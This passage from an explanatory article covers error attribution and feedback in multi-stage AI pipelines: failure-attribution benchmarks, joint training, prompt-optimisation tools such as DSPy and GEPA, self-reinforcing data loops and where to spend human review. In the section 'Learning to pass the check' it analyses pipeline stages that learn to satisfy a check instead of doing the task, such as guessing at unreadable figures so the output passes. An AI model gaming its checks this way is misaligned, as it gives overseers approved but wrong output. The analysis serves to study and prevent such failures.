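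Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model. The graph added 11 correct answers across the 125 logs from assembled teams and 4 across the 58 logs from Magentic-One. Even the best method misses the step in seven out of ten of the longer logs.

The benchmarks have weaknesses. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, so a method can score better by favouring early steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only how much a method improves on a guess based on position. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. It has 12,326 runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). But planted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't, and *Auditing Failure Attribution*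 (2026) found such traces in Who&When Pro. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several defensible answers for one failure, which seems more realistic than insisting on one.

Feedback across runs can still be useful when many verdicts are wrong, because the developer only needs to know which stage fails most often. On the Magentic-One logs, every method Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

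This stops working if the wrong verdicts favour one stage. Suppose extraction causes 60 out of 100 failed reports, computation 25 and writing 15. A judge that is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two stages at random attributes 44, 30 and 26 failures to them, which keeps the stages in the right order. But if the judge identifies every writing error and 60% of the earlier errors, and attributes the rest to writing, the counts become 36, 15 and 49. The developer would then start with writing, which causes the fewest failures.

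### Training all the stages together

If the stages are neural networks that pass numbers to one another, training can reduce the final error without first identifying which stage caused it. Training calculates a gradient, which measures how much the final error would change if each parameter changed slightly. For an early stage, the chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects of each step from that stage's output to the final result. Training then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the final error.

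In a minimal example, the extraction stage multiplies the true costs by a, and a later stage multiplies the result by b. At the start a is 0.9 and b is 1, so costs of 60 come out as 54. Many small gradient steps raise both factors until their product is 1, at about a = 0.954 and b = 1.049. The final figure is now 60, but the extraction stage passes on 57.2.

The later stage has adapted to the 57.2, but a person who inspects the handoff sees a wrong cost figure, and a new stage that reads it will produce wrong results. Factors of 0.5 and 2 would give the same final result, since the final error depends only on the product of the two factors. In a real network the handoff may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can tell how to interpret them. Developers can limit the problem by also penalising the difference between the intermediate figure and the true one, which pushes the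 factor *a* towards 1.

UniAD, a driving system that Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), combines both kinds of training. Its modules track objects, map the road, predict movement and plan a path. They train together, but each also has its own target, so people can still inspect the intermediate results. In one comparison, the planned paths had a collision rate of 0.94% when the modules shared only their visual input, and 0.43% when they also fed into one another. Both versions trained jointly, so the experiment shows the value of the connections more than the value of joint training.

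The test also replayed recorded drives, so no other car reacted to the plan. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that a simple network could score about as well on such tests without camera input, using only the car's own motion.

In Papi and colleagues' comparison of speech translation systems, cascades did better overall than single models, even though a transcript leaves out tone of voice, which a single model could use. Training data may explain part of this, because a cascade can learn from transcribed recordings and translated texts, which are both more plentiful than recordings paired with translations. The compared systems also differed in size and training, so the result doesn't show what joint training would do for a given cascade.

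Joint training usually requires one organisation to control every stage. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes products built from models and datasets that belong to several organisations. An update by one supplier can break a product further down the chain, and the company selling that product may be unable to undo the effect. The paper also shows that explanations of a system's decisions become less faithful as the supply chain gets longer or wider.

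### Rewriting the instructions

Gradients don't pass easily through text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Chains of language models therefore often learn by changing the stages' instructions instead.

DSPy, a programming framework by Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), can improve each stage using the final score, without identifying which stage caused an error. The developer describes what each stage receives and returns, and supplies a way to score the final output. The software runs the pipeline on training examples, keeps the runs that scored well, and adds each stage's inputs and outputs from those runs to that stage's prompt as worked examples. With GPT-3.5, this generally beat standard prompts with a few examples by more than 25%. A run that scores well can still contain a bad step, such as a miscopied figure that a later stage dropped, and DSPy may then use that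 step as a worked example.

TextGrad (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses written criticism in place of gradients. A language model criticises the final output, then works out in further calls how each earlier output or instruction should change. When GPT-4o used this method to rewrite GPT-3.5's instructions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy. On school maths problems, both methods raised it from 72.9% to 81.1%. These tasks have only one stage, so they don't test whether criticism stays accurate when it is passed back through several.

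GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a model read records of several runs, including any error messages, and propose new instructions for one stage at a time. It keeps versions that do best on at least one training example, even if their average score is mediocre, so that good solutions to rare cases aren't lost. GEPA scored up to 20 percentage points higher than reinforcement learning that used 24,000 runs, and needed as little as one thirty-fifth as many runs, though its advantage was smaller on average.

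Some newer methods give each component its own reward. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) describes one that estimates a component's contribution by rerunning the components after it. Another method compares different actions that an agent took in the same situation. It needs no extra runs, but it works only if a single agent encounters the same situation more than once.

Testing 20 versions of the instructions for a five-stage chain on 50 examples takes 5,000 model calls, and the results can be misleading. If all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 80%, the best will still score about 90% on those examples by luck. The developer therefore has to test the best-scoring version on examples not used to select it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which evolves the software around a model, keeps all four of its test benchmarks out of both training and selection for this reason.

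### Learning to pass the check

A pipeline that learns from a score improves whatever the score measures. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a pipeline that published 26 guides to AI tools in five months and promoted them on social media. Twice a week, an automatic analysis scored the posts and rewrote a file of rules that the topic-selection and writing stages had to follow. A human operator could override any rule.

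The score was the number of reactions, plus three times the comments, plus twice the shares. Readers had to comment with a keyword to receive a guide, so comments dominated. The top post had 523 reactions, 1,711 comments and 7 shares, and comments made up 91% of its score of 5,670. In the analysis, posts with a keyword scored higher than posts without one, 314 against 183. But only two posts had no keyword, and one would expect such a difference when comments carry the most weight and readers must comment to receive the guide.

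The loop sometimes corrected itself. It dropped a rule that favoured opening with the creator's own story after such posts did badly. Another style of opening scored 1.83 times the average in the first period and became the default, but it scored only about 1.3 times the average in the next. The first result was probably partly due to luck. Hernandez and colleagues say that none of these numbers measures whether readers learned anything, although the guides were meant to teach.

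Even a check that measures the right thing can make a feedback loop go wrong because of the errors it misses. Suppose 5% of an extraction stage's outputs contain an error that the check catches 90% of the time, and another 5% contain an error that it catches only 10% of the time. The developer retrains the stage on the outputs that pass, and the stage then reproduces the mix of correct and incorrect outputs in that training data.

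| | Easily caught errors | Mostly missed errors | All errors | Rejected by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| After one round | 0.5% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| After two rounds | 0.1% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The stage has improved, but much less than the check suggests. Rejections have fallen by 90% and errors by 56%.

Rewarding a stage when its output passes a later check can even train it to guess when it should leave a blank. Suppose the check rejects every blank and 20% of guesses at unreadable figures are right. If the check accepts all the right guesses and 70% of the wrong ones, guesses pass 76% of the time. The stage learns to guess, and 56% of the unreadable figures become errors that the check has approved.

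### Outputs that return as training data

Some loops form without anyone designing them. In an example from Hopkins and colleagues, a company uses a language model to write articles, and the model's developer later collects those articles from the web to train the next version. Companies usually know their direct suppliers but not the suppliers' own sources, so both the company and the developer may miss the loop.

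A prediction can also determine which data the system collects next. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies feedback loops and cites evidence that crime prediction systems such as PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. If police record more crime where they patrol more, such predictions can produce data that seem to confirm them.

The same thing can happen with checks on filings. Suppose the extraction stage gets 10% of filings wrong for both banks and retailers. In a first sample of 100 filings from each, it gets 12 bank filings and 8 retailer filings wrong by chance. The company can check 100 more filings a month, and a model decides which ones.

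If the model divides the checks in proportion to the errors found so far, 60 go to banks and 40 to retailers. On average, these checks find 6 errors for banks and 4 for retailers, which brings the totals to 18 and 12. The ratio is still 3 to 2, so next month's checks are split the same way. Each month's results seem to confirm that banks cause more errors, although the true error rates are equal.

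Dividing the errors by the number of checks would show this, since 6 out of 60 and 4 out of 40 are both 10%. But even that fails if the model assigns every check to the industry with the higher estimated rate. After ten months it has data on 1,100 bank filings with about 112 errors, or 10.2%, but its estimate for retailers is still the original 8% because no new retailer filings are checked. Checking a few randomly chosen filings each month would correct that estimate.

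Hernandez and colleagues' pipeline has a similar weakness. Its rules include a list of rejected ideas that the writing stage may not try again, such as posts that only announce news. If one of those ideas failed by chance, the operator would have to override the rule to find out.

### Which review improves the system most

Human reviewers can provide better feedback than an automatic score, but their time is limited. The review that would help most today may also not be the one that would teach the system most. Heydari (2026) examines this problem in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, using a mathematical model of a three-stage workflow. Each stage has an AI component and a human specialist, and a case succeeds only if all three stages are right. Four cases arrive in each period, but there is time to review only one stage of one case.

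The AI at each stage starts out wrong 40% of the time, and its specialist corrects 40% of the errors in the outputs he or she reviews. A review can have lasting effects:

- The specialist has a 25% chance of improving with practice, from correcting 40% of errors to 65% and then 90%.
- If the specialist corrects an error, the AI has an 80% chance of learning from it, and its error rate falls from 40% to 25% and then 10%.

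Call the stages A, B and C. With 20 periods left, suppose A's specialist corrects 90% of errors and its AI is wrong 25% of the time, while B and C are still at their starting levels. A review saves a case if it corrects an error at one stage and the other two stages are right. The chances are:

- Reviewing A: 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 8.1%
- Reviewing B: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 7.2%

Reviewing A therefore helps more today, and A's AI is also more likely than B's to improve after the review (18% against 13%). But the best long-run policy is to review B or C. B's specialist can still learn, which makes later reviews of B more productive, whereas A's specialist is already at the highest level.

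The best policy produced 29.15 successful cases over 30 periods, after a deduction for reviews and with slightly less weight on later periods. Choosing a stage at random produced 26.30, and the best schedule fixed in advance produced 26.62. When Heydari assumed that specialists don't improve, the gain over the best fixed schedule fell from 2.53 cases to 1.04. When the AI couldn't learn, the gain almost disappeared.

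A simple rule did practically as well as the best policy. It reviews the stage with the least accurate AI and breaks ties by choosing the stage with the better specialist. Reviews stop once every AI has reached its highest level, and the last review happens only if its immediate benefit exceeds its cost.

The model leaves out several difficulties of real pipelines. In the model, the stages can work in parallel, so no error passes from one to the next, and a review never spoils correct work. The organisation also knows exactly how accurate every AI and specialist is. In practice, it would have to estimate this from failed cases, and a wrong estimate could send reviews to the wrong stage. The rule also needs regular information about stages that nobody is currently reviewing, for the same reason that the model choosing which filings to check needed a few picked at random.
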